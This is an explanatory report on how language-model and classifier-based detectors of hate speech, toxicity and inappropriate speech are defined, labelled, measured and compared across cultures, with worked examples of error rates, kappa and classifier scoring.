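# Detecting unethical and inappropriate speech with language models: benchmarks, error rates and cultural context

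## What a speech detector is asked to decide

Automated speech detection uses software to judge whether a text is acceptable. Social platforms use it to find posts that break the law or their own rules. Companies that run chatbots use it to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The software is called a classifier because it assigns each text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful, usually based on a score. Increasingly, the classifier is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and able to follow instructions written in ordinary language.

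Researchers and companies agree less on what a speech detector should look for than on how to build one. They build detectors for hate speech, toxicity, offensive language, unethical speech and inappropriate speech. These categories overlap, but a detector built for one will make mistakes when someone uses it to find another.

### Five overlapping labels

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to it. A protected group shares a trait, such as race, religion or disability, that a law or rule protects from attack. "People from that country are too lazy to hold a job" is a mild example of hate speech. Whether a remark is hate speech depends more on its target than on its vocabulary. *THOS* (2023), a set of hand-labelled tweets, distinguishes making fun of someone's sunburn after a beach party, which is not hate speech, from joking about skin colour, which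 can be.

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used toxicity scorer Perspective API, defines toxicity as the likelihood that readers will find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion. "Silliest comment in the thread, go and read a book" is fairly toxic by this definition, though it mentions no group. The definition assumes that toxic comments drive readers away, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time those people spent on the site, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers there.

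Offensive language is the loosest of the five. The guidelines for *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled datasets in African languages, describe it as words used in an inappropriate way, including swearing, name-calling and profanity, which may upset or embarrass people. "The damn bus is late again" could qualify, though it targets nobody. How offensive language relates to hate speech depends on the definitions used. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) treats every hateful text as offensive, but not every offensive text as hateful. In *THOS*, about 55% of the texts labelled as hate speech contained no offensive language. Both can be right, because the taxonomy uses "offensive" to mean malevolent intent towards a person or group, while *THOS* seems to use it to mean offensive wording. But a classifier trained on one scheme and tested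 on the other would look worse than it is.

Unethical speech breaks a moral rule, or approves of breaking one, whether or not it abuses anyone. *A New Dataset for Korean Toxic Comment Detection* (Park, Na and Park, 2021) gives the example of a comment that trying drugs once or twice does no harm. The comment insults nobody, but the paper's guidelines class it as promoting crime, one of thirteen categories that also include insult, threat, obscenity and eight kinds of hate.

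Inappropriate speech breaks a norm of its setting, such as a rule of politeness, rank or taboo. "You're so grown up now!" is fine from a grandparent but inappropriate from an employee to a boss. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Your spouse needs professional help*. They asked people to imagine a message passing between two parties in one of 49 relationships and to say whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. They estimated that roughly 19% of the appropriate messages in a large set of conversations could seem inappropriate in some other relationship. Perspective API detected only about one in ten of the inappropriate messages in their test, as one would expect, since it receives the words but not the relationship. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) uses a broader definition, under which an argument can be inappropriate because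 it is too emotional to let the reader weigh the issue, or because the spelling is very bad.

The sentence "With respect, women should not be allowed to vote" contains no offensive word, but many rules would class it as hate speech because it advocates denying people a right based on their sex. Most people would also call it unethical. Its toxicity is hard to judge because the phrasing is polite, yet women reading it might well leave the discussion. Whether it is inappropriate depends on the setting. It would be acceptable from a student assigned to argue that side in a class on the history of suffrage, but not from a manager in a staff meeting.

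### The same sentence under a law, a platform rule and a research definition

Even with the label fixed as "hate speech", the voting sentence gets different answers from different rulebooks.

European Union law is the narrowest of the three considered here. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, disability and sexual orientation, so the sentence falls outside the provision whether or not it incites violence or hatred. Member states may also punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. The Council of the European Union accepted in the preamble that legal traditions differ too much for full harmonisation.

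*HatePRISM* (2025), a comparison of national laws, platform policies and datasets, found that most of the countries it examined regulate hate speech, but only 43% have a specific definition of online hate speech. In the United States, freedom of speech protects hate speech.

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a longer list of traits. Besides race, religion and ethnic or national origin, it covers sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, caste, disability and serious illness. It prohibits direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, and these attacks include denying someone the right to political participation, so the voting sentence breaks the rule. "Women should not serve in the army" does not, because Meta makes an exception for arguments about limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender. A classifier could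 not infer this exception from a general idea of hatefulness, so it needs the policy's specific rules.

The research definition in *AfriHate* covers public speech that expresses hate, or encourages violence, towards people on the basis of race, religion, gender and other characteristics. An annotator, a person who labels texts for training or testing a classifier, has to decide whether a polite sentence expresses hate. An annotator who decides that it doesn't has little choice but to mark it neutral, because it contains no bad language.

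Datasets differ as much as laws do in how they define hate speech. According to *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018), a dataset that Davidson and colleagues released in 2017 counts language meant to insult or humiliate a targeted group as hate speech. In the hate speech dataset used in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024), annotators labeled humiliation, taunts and insults "offensive" and kept "hate" for graver cases such as threats and incitement to violence. An insult to an ethnic group can therefore be hate in one dataset and merely offensive in the other. Park and colleagues count contempt for people's political leanings as a kind of hate, which neither the EU list nor Meta's covers. Of 135 hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 23 had no definition, 71 used one from earlier work, and 41 had their own.

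Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, compared definitions from bodies such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe with the policies of five social media companies, and found that all of them combine a protected target with hostile content. They differ on which groups count, how severe the hostility must be, and what serves as evidence of it. On the last point, *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes that definitions usually rely on the speaker's intention, the content, or the effect on the victim, so a careless joke can meet a definition based on effect but not one based on intention.

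The definition of hate speech a classifier is given affects the errors it makes. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions, mostly from research papers, platform policies and official documents, with two written by chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. They recombined most of the elements into new definitions and used these in the instructions for three language models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. For some combinations of model and dataset, a more detailed definition mainly reduced the amount of hate the model missed, while for others it mainly reduced the number of harmless texts the model wrongly flagged. The models are small and old, so the effects may differ in size on current ones, but someone still has to choose the definition for any model that works from instructions.

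Definitions also change over time. The change log on Meta's policy page shows that an earlier version banned calling people "abnormal" on the basis of any protected trait. The current version allows it when the basis is gender or sexual orientation. A classifier tuned to the old rule would now wrongly flag such posts.

### Platforms and chatbots

On a platform, the text is a post that other people can read, and the company can remove it, show it to fewer people, attach a warning or pass it to a human moderator. The post may be subject to national law as well as the company's rules. Meta, for example, lets users in the European Union file a separate legal request if they think a post breaks their own country's hate speech law. The classifier may not be given any of the post's context, such as the thread, the author or the community's habits.

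Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and a detector has two texts to judge, the user's message and the model's reply. Developers often give this work to a guard model, a language model trained to label a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The developer can block flagged text or have the chatbot decline. One hard case is a user who pastes in an abusive message they have received and asks how to answer it. A filter that blocks the request because of the pasted words denies help to the person who was abused.

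Concern about what chatbots themselves say goes back further. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and soon withdrew it after it picked up abusive language from its users. Park and colleagues built their Korean dataset after a controversy in early 2021 over sexual harassment and hate speech involving the chatbot Iruda. *Eagle* (2024) later drew on real conversations, taking unethical utterances from a log of 90,665 exchanges between people and ChatGPT and sorting them into social bias, opinion bias, toxic language and immorality. It would be strange to police opinion bias on a platform, where people come to share their opinions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned the labels, which therefore reflect the models' judgement rather than that of human annotators.

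### From word lists to language models

Early detection work often relied on word lists, and some of it counted every use of certain terms as hate speech, as *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) recounts. To avoid this, Davidson and colleagues in 2017 collected tweets containing terms from a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech and told annotators to judge each tweet as a whole, however offensive any single word in it was. The annotators labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and only 6% hateful, so a filter that removed both kinds would take down about fourteen tweets for each hateful one. Datasets like this were used to train the next generation of detectors, classifiers that learn from labelled examples which patterns go with which label. Perspective API offered a free toxicity classifier from 2017; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*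 sets the service's last day as December 31, 2026, and gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason. By then many users had moved to large language models, which need only a written instruction and no labelled examples of their own. This makes the rule easy to change, but Girón and colleagues cite evidence that different models often disagree markedly about the same text. Their remedy is to ask the model ten narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a protected target and whether the speaker is endorsing the words or quoting them, and to let a simple decision tree assign the final label.

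### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whatever the method, a yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. Suppose moderators have read 100 posts and agreed that 20 break the rules. A classifier then judges the same 100, with these invented results:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rules | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
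| Post is acceptable | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A false positive is an acceptable text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violating text that it misses. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- False positive rate, the share of all acceptable posts that the classifier flags: 8 / 80 = 10%.
- Recall, the share of real violations that it flags: 16 / 20 = 80%.
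- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are real violations: 16 / 24 = 67%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

The false positive rate and precision both depend on the same eight wrongly flagged posts, and people often confuse them. A company could truthfully report that it flags only one acceptable post in ten, even though a third of the posts it flags are acceptable. In practice, violations are usually much rarer than one post in five, which makes precision worse. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 88% here, but this is not very informative because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 80%.

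Many studies report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is 0.92 for the acceptable posts above, and averaging this with the 0.73 for the other class gives a macro-F1 of 0.83. This score is higher than 0.73 even though the detector's decisions are the same.

F1 also weights false positives and false negatives equally, so it can hide a trade-off between them. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) compares a baseline that uses keywords and emotional tone with HateBERT, a language model for abusive text, fine-tuned for the task. The baseline had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.75, while HateBERT had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.55. HateBERT's F1 was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.36, but it missed 45% of the dehumanizing passages and the baseline missed only 25%.

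Whether that is progress depends on whom each mistake harms. A false positive harms the speaker, who loses a post or gets a refusal from a chatbot. The speaker is often engaged in counter-speech, which means quoting or mentioning hate to oppose it. A false negative harms the target, who has to read the abuse, and others in the same group, who learn that it stays up. Rule-makers do favor either speakers or targets. Meta allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it, but says it may remove the post if their intention is unclear, which puts the risk on the speaker. American law protects most hate speech from the state, which leaves more of the risk with the target.

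Both errors can affect the same people. Members of a minority may have their harmless posts taken down while abuse against them stays up. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they removed both too much and too little. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes how both errors can happen outside English. Detectors miss hate in languages with little labelled data, and systems that translate a post before judging it can lose its meaning and censor marginalised speakers.

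## How human judgments become labels, and why labels differ between people and countries

People who label speech seldom agree as completely as the moderators in the worked example above, who agreed on which 20 of 100 posts broke the rules. Someone has to turn the labelers' differing judgments into one label per text, and researchers then measure every classifier's errors against those labels.

### From guidelines to a majority vote

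In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) describe in unusual detail how they collected people's judgments about which comments on Arabic-language YouTube videos are sexist. Their dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Because sexist comments are fairly rare, they used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find likely ones and sampled those more heavily.

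The annotators followed written guidelines that define a comment as sexist if it demeans women, discriminates against them, reinforces stereotypes about them or justifies harm to them. The guidelines describe eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of a particular woman for something unrelated to her gender. They still leave room for judgment. For example, a comment telling women to dress modestly could express a stereotype about women or give ordinary religious advice.

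Three native speakers labelled all the comments in each dialect. In a first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. They then required annotators to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and live there. This makes the labels a better record of how people raised in Egypt, for example, judge Egyptian comments, but it also removes some disagreement by excluding people who would have labelled comments differently. To catch carelessness, they hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of these correctly.

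The next step is to measure how far the annotators agree. The plain percentage is misleading, because two people who call nearly everything acceptable will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged texts at random, but at their own actual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

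Suppose two annotators read 100 posts. Both call the same 12 hateful, each calls another 8 hateful that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 72. They agree on 84 posts, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.84. Each flags 20% of posts, so by chance they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes the expected agreement, pₑ, 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Most of the observed agreement comes from the 72 posts that both accepted. Of the 28 posts that at least one annotator called hateful, they agreed on only 12.

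Kappa also depends on how common the flagged category is. If the two annotators still disagreed about 16 posts but jointly flagged only 2, they would agree on 84% of posts as before, but kappa would drop to 0.11.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by measuring how often a randomly chosen pair agrees. In MuDAS, all three annotators agreed on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the other 34.1%. A random pair always agrees on the unanimous comments and agrees a third of the time on the split ones, so overall agreement is 0.659 + 0.341 / 3 = 0.77. About 42% of all votes were for "sexist", so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.42² + 0.58² = 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.53. Many researchers instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that uses the same scale and can handle missing labels. Values between 0.35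 and 0.55 are common for hate speech.

Finally, the dataset's makers usually take a majority vote. If three of five annotators call the sentence "They should learn some manners before they come here" hateful, the dataset lists it as hateful, just as it would if all five had. The label does not record how close the vote was, who disagreed, or why. If a classifier then fails to flag the sentence, the result counts as a false negative, even though two of the five annotators did not consider the sentence hateful either.

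The label also depends partly on chance. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the sentence hateful, the majority vote of a random panel of five will be "hateful" about 68% of the time and "not hateful" the other 32%. Whether the classifier's answer counts as wrong therefore depends partly on who was on the panel.

### What classifiers do with disputed posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% had votes only for "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

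That leaves 57% of disputes in which at least one annotator thought the post was normal and at least one did not. If a platform removes both hateful and offensive posts, only these disputes affect what gets removed, since the posts in the other disputes would be removed either way.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to predict the labels. When trained on majority votes, it matched the majority label on 80.1% of the posts that annotators agreed on and 57.9% of the disputed ones, a gap of 22 points. Training it instead on the proportion of votes for each label, which reflects how divided the annotators were, made almost no difference. A third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, trained on that person's labels, and averaged the results. Its accuracy was slightly higher on agreed posts but fell to 54.5% on disputed ones,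 which widened the gap to 28 points.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. When a vote splits two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. All three classifiers did worse than that, so they have a real weakness on disputed posts. The widening to 28 points is weaker evidence against learning from individual annotators, because averaging 106 outputs amounts to holding another vote, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, and the test still treats the majority's answer as the correct one. Correct predictions of the dissenters' labels would therefore count as errors. The third version did have one advantage, which was lower confidence in its errors. On the hateful/offensive posts, that confidence averaged 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the version trained on majority votes.

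Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using a model's low confidence to pick out disputed posts for human review, but the results on MuDAS are discouraging. Given one disputed and one undisputed comment, the best of the fine-tuned Arabic models rated the disputed one as more uncertain 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies and 50% for guessing. When asked to predict how many of the three annotators would label a comment "sexist", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than the word-frequency model on most of the test sets.

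In Arabic, too, GPT-5.6 Terra and the models fine-tuned on majority labels were wrong more often on disputed comments (30–45%) than on unanimous ones (9–23%). GPT-5.6 Terra's overall macro-F1 was 0.80, close to the 0.77 of AraBERT, the better of the two fine-tuned models. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with roughly half for the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models more often missed sexism that was implied or phrased as advice about women's proper role.

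Bazaid and Zubiaga looked at 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the fine-tuned models got right. The largest group, 35 of them, was religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had accepted 23 of the 35. GPT-5.6 Terra applied a stricter standard than the annotators, even though its instructions contained their own definition. In the Moroccan data, where the annotators differed most, two of them flagged more than half of the comments and the third flagged 35%. The model agreed with the first two 83–85% of the time and with the third 73% of the time.

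### Labels made by language models

Labelling abusive speech is unpleasant for annotators and expensive for researchers, who increasingly use language models to do it instead. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works as well as human labelling for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416 in total, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority votes of human annotators.

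With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. With all of GPT-5.2's labels, they did better on three of the four underlying models. On ModernGBERT, for example, macro-F1 was 0.77 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.73 with human labels. Much of the advantage therefore came from being able to afford more labels. The balance between false positives and false negatives was nearly the same with GPT-5.2's labels as with human labels. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, produced relatively more false positives.

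GPT-5.2's labels depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Hakimi and colleagues asked it in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant, it flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition. When they instead asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, the share dropped to 34%, almost exactly the human rate. But GPT-5.2 still flagged comments about border control at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate, and the gap was similar in every other version they tried. A classifier trained on such labels could easily cause posts that argue for stricter border checks to be removed.

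Classifiers trained on language models' labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Confidence was above 0.9 for 11–30% of errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's, compared with 2–14% with human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human moderators would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes if its classifier were trained on a model's labels.

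Models used as annotators also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five older models, including GPT-4o, judged whether chatbot replies about drugs and weapons were safe, and any two of them disagreed on 10–20% of the replies. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) used three inexpensive models from different families as the panel of annotators for its meme dataset. The models in such a panel may share blind spots, as those in the TikTok study did on border control, and then a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that people would agree.

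### The same post in different countries

Most datasets come with no information about where their annotators live. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, listed seven earlier English datasets and could give the annotators' countries for only one. To test whether an annotator's country affects the labels, they built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered 600 from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa, using local terms for groups that often attract abuse. Five people in each of those four countries and five in the United States labelled every post, and the majority vote in each country became that country's label.

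The panels from all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. The Australian and British panels labelled a complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" as hateful, but the panel in Singapore, where Malays are a large minority, did not. Understanding a joke about trees in Harlem requires knowing that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood, and only the South African panel did not label it hateful. The panels agreed less on the locally gathered posts than on the mostly American ones.

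For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the version in their own language. The American panel labelled 51% of the memes hateful and the Chinese panel 63%. Only the German panel saw hate in a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". The caption alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences and a fierce argument about refugees followed.

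Two panels of five would differ somewhat even if nationality made no difference, since each is a small sample of people. Both research teams therefore mixed all their annotators together, drew random panels of five, and measured how often two such panels agreed:

| Share of texts given the same label | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Two random mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Two countries, on average | 79% | 74% |
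| The two countries that agreed most | 84% (Australia, UK) | 78% (US, Germany) |
| The two countries that agreed least | 74% (Singapore, South Africa) | 67% (US, India) |

In CREHate, two countries disagreed on about 21% of posts on average, while two random panels disagreed on 19%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have appeared between any two small groups of annotators. The national effect is statistically clear in both datasets, but it is modest on average and large only for particular pairs of countries and particular subjects. On memes about transgender people, the American and Chinese panels agreed only 42% of the time, which is less than coin-flipping would give, although this was one topic out of fifteen and the figure rests on few memes.

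*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered far more places in less depth. Its 4,309 participants, in 21 countries grouped into eight regions, rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English texts and answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Ratings differed between regions, and people's moral values helped explain their ratings. But agreement within each region was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a moderator would learn little from someone's region about whether that person would find a given text offensive.

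Davani and colleagues also provide a yes-or-no version of their 0-to-4 ratings, in which 2 or higher counts as offensive. Two people who answer 1 and 2 therefore count as disagreeing, while two who answer 2 and 4 count as agreeing. Some of the disagreement in any yes-or-no dataset probably comes from similarly small differences.

In CREHate, labels differed significantly by the annotators' race, gender and education, as well as by nationality. People in the same targeted group can also disagree, for instance about slurs used against them.

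Swear words are another source of disagreement between countries. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the CREHate posts that countries labelled differently and judged the likely reason for each disagreement. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive topics and then by swearing, because the same word can sound much harsher in one country than in another. Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *SweEval*, likewise write that a swear word can be mild in one culture and deeply offensive in another, but their experiments test whether chatbots will swear on request. Neither study measured the variation directly by having people in several countries rate the strength of the same words. This variation matters because a classifier that learned a word's strength from one country's annotators will wrongly flag casual swearing in countries where the word is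 milder and miss insults in countries where it is harsher.

A classifier trained on one country's labels learns that country's judgments. Lee and colleagues found that the late 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the American labels in CREHate 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. On posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, the figures were 95% for the United States and 87% for Singapore, so messier labels from Singapore don't explain the gap. Naming the country in the question did not help. Bui and colleagues tested five image-reading models across 50 combinations of model, language and input, and the answers were closest to the American labels in 42 of them. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

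The largest differences come from an earlier experiment. Lee, Jung and Oh (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, trained one classifier on Korean data, one on English and one on Arabic. They then machine-translated each test set into the other two languages and gave it to the other two classifiers. The table shows the false negative rate, the share of hateful texts that each classifier missed:

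| Hateful texts from | Korean classifier | English classifier | Arabic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean data | 32% | 76% | 91% |
| English data | 77% | 18% | 91% |
| Arabic data | 90% | 83% | 39% |

The Arabic classifier missed 91% of the hate in the English data, five times as much as the English classifier did. False positives fell in every case because the classifiers flagged so little of the foreign material.

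Some of these misses clearly happened because the targets were unfamiliar. The Korean and Arabic classifiers missed more than 95% of the abuse aimed at victims of mass shootings, while the English classifier missed 23%. The Korean and English classifiers missed almost all the abuse aimed at social groups in the Arab world, such as the Bedouin, while the Arabic classifier missed 47%. Unfamiliarity explains the misses on gender-based abuse less well. Nearly half of the hate in the Arabic training data was based on gender, yet the Arabic classifier still missed at least 95% of the Korean hate aimed at women or men. Lee, Jung and Oh suggest that Arabic and Korean annotators have different standards for what counts as gender-based hate.

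The experiment can't show how much of the gap is cultural. When Lee, Jung and Oh checked a sample of the translations, only about 70% conveyed the original meaning properly. Hate speech also made up about 11% of the Arabic test set but 41% of the English one. A classifier trained on little hate speech rarely flags anything, so it misses a lot in any culture's data. The fivefold figure is best read as a warning about moving a classifier from one place to another, rather than as a measure of how far two cultures differ.

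### Noise, unclear rules and different values

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. They assume that each text has a right answer, that annotators sometimes miss it because they are tired or misread something, and that a majority vote cancels out these mistakes. Others think that much of the disagreement comes from differences in values, and that a vote simply overrules some annotators. This affects how to interpret a classifier's error rate. A label that contradicts the majority is usually wrong if disagreement is noise, but it may only match the minority's judgment if annotators disagree because of their values.

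There is good evidence that some of the disagreement between annotators is noise. In their first trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators about anti-immigrant hostility in a single step and got a kappa of 0.175. After they split the question into two, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the annotators' values are unlikely to have changed that much. Hakimi and colleagues also had an expert relabel 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and agreed with individual crowdworkers more than they agreed with one another. We would expect this if crowdworkers each made different mistakes and voting removed many of them.

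Oesterling and colleagues found clear mistakes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot had answered well.

MuDAS allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Bazaid and Zubiaga showed annotators 96 comments a second time, in a later batch, and on average each annotator gave the same label on 93.4% of them. Annotators therefore contradicted themselves on about 7% of the repeated comments, while two different annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments. If inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, the two rates should be about the same, so by this estimate it explains less than a third of the disagreement. The estimate could be too low, because some annotators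 may have remembered their earlier answers, and it rests on only 96 comments, but much of the disagreement remains unexplained.

The remaining disagreement looks more like a difference in standards. The three Moroccan annotators did well on the comments with clear answers, yet one of them called 33% of all the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of these pairs, both people highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs chose different labels despite highlighting exactly the same words, so they had evidently noticed the same things in the post. But with only three votes per post and no information about the annotators, Muhumuza and colleagues could not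 tell whether culture, personal taste or chance caused the difference.

In the country studies, the differences also follow a pattern, which careless mistakes would not. In CREHate, countries with more distant cultural norms, as measured by a standard index, agreed less often about hate speech, with a correlation of −0.66 across only ten pairs of countries. For Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why the two panels had disagreed about particular memes. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 5% were language errors. People chosen for their knowledge of two cultures may be inclined to offer cultural explanations, so the true share of cultural reasons could be lower.

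Oesterling and colleagues argue that a third cause, unclear rules, is easily mistaken for either of the others. In DICES, some annotators marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to an offensive remark, while the experts who set the official answers considered such replies safe. The annotators hadn't misread anything, and their values may not have been unusual either, since the rules did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. A clearer rule would have resolved the ambiguity, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether a chatbot ought to object, and some people would disagree with that decision.

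Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of annotators that a clearer rule might not remove. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The causes need different remedies. Better training and simpler questions reduce mistakes, and more precise guidelines reduce ambiguity. Adding annotators helps with random mistakes but doesn't resolve differences in values. If 60% of people consider a sentence hateful, the majority of a five-person panel will label it hateful about 68% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel will do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel's label is very reliable, but 40% of people still disagree with it. Someone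 then has to decide whose judgment the classifier should follow, and some newer methods predict the judgment of a chosen group instead of the overall majority.

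## How classifiers turn a text into a score, and how far they agree

Most classifiers give each text a number, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a direct yes or no, and whoever runs the classifier flags every text above a chosen threshold. How the number is produced and what it means depend on the classifier's design. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, compares newly trained hate speech detectors with 14 existing ones of various designs. The 14 are three fine-tuned encoders, nine general language models that work from a written instruction, OpenAI's moderation service, and Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3.

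### Four designs

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into numbers instead of continuing it. The best-known example is BERT, which Muhumuza and colleagues trained on HateXplain. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder then adjusts every vector using the others, so "trash" ends up with different numbers in "take out the trash" and "those people are trash". Usually, a special marker at the start of the text has its own vector, h, which represents the whole text. Girón and colleagues used this set-up as one of their baselines.

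A final layer multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The logistic function then converts the total, z, into a score, p, between 0 and 1:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 1.4 gives 0.80. A classifier with several classes computes a z for each class and turns these into scores with the softmax function, which divides each class's e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. If "hateful", "offensive" and "normal" have z values of 2, 1 and 0, their scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

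Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights, usually throughout the encoder as well as in the final layer, on labelled examples. For each example, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 if the label is "hateful" and 0 if it isn't:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The program then changes the weights slightly to make the loss smaller. A score of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 if the label is "hateful" and 1.61 if it isn't. A score of 0.99 for a text labeled "not hateful" gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the score for a kind of text equals the share of such texts labeled "hateful". The score therefore estimates how often similar texts had that label in the training data, and it can mislead on a platform where hate is rarer or people judge it differently.

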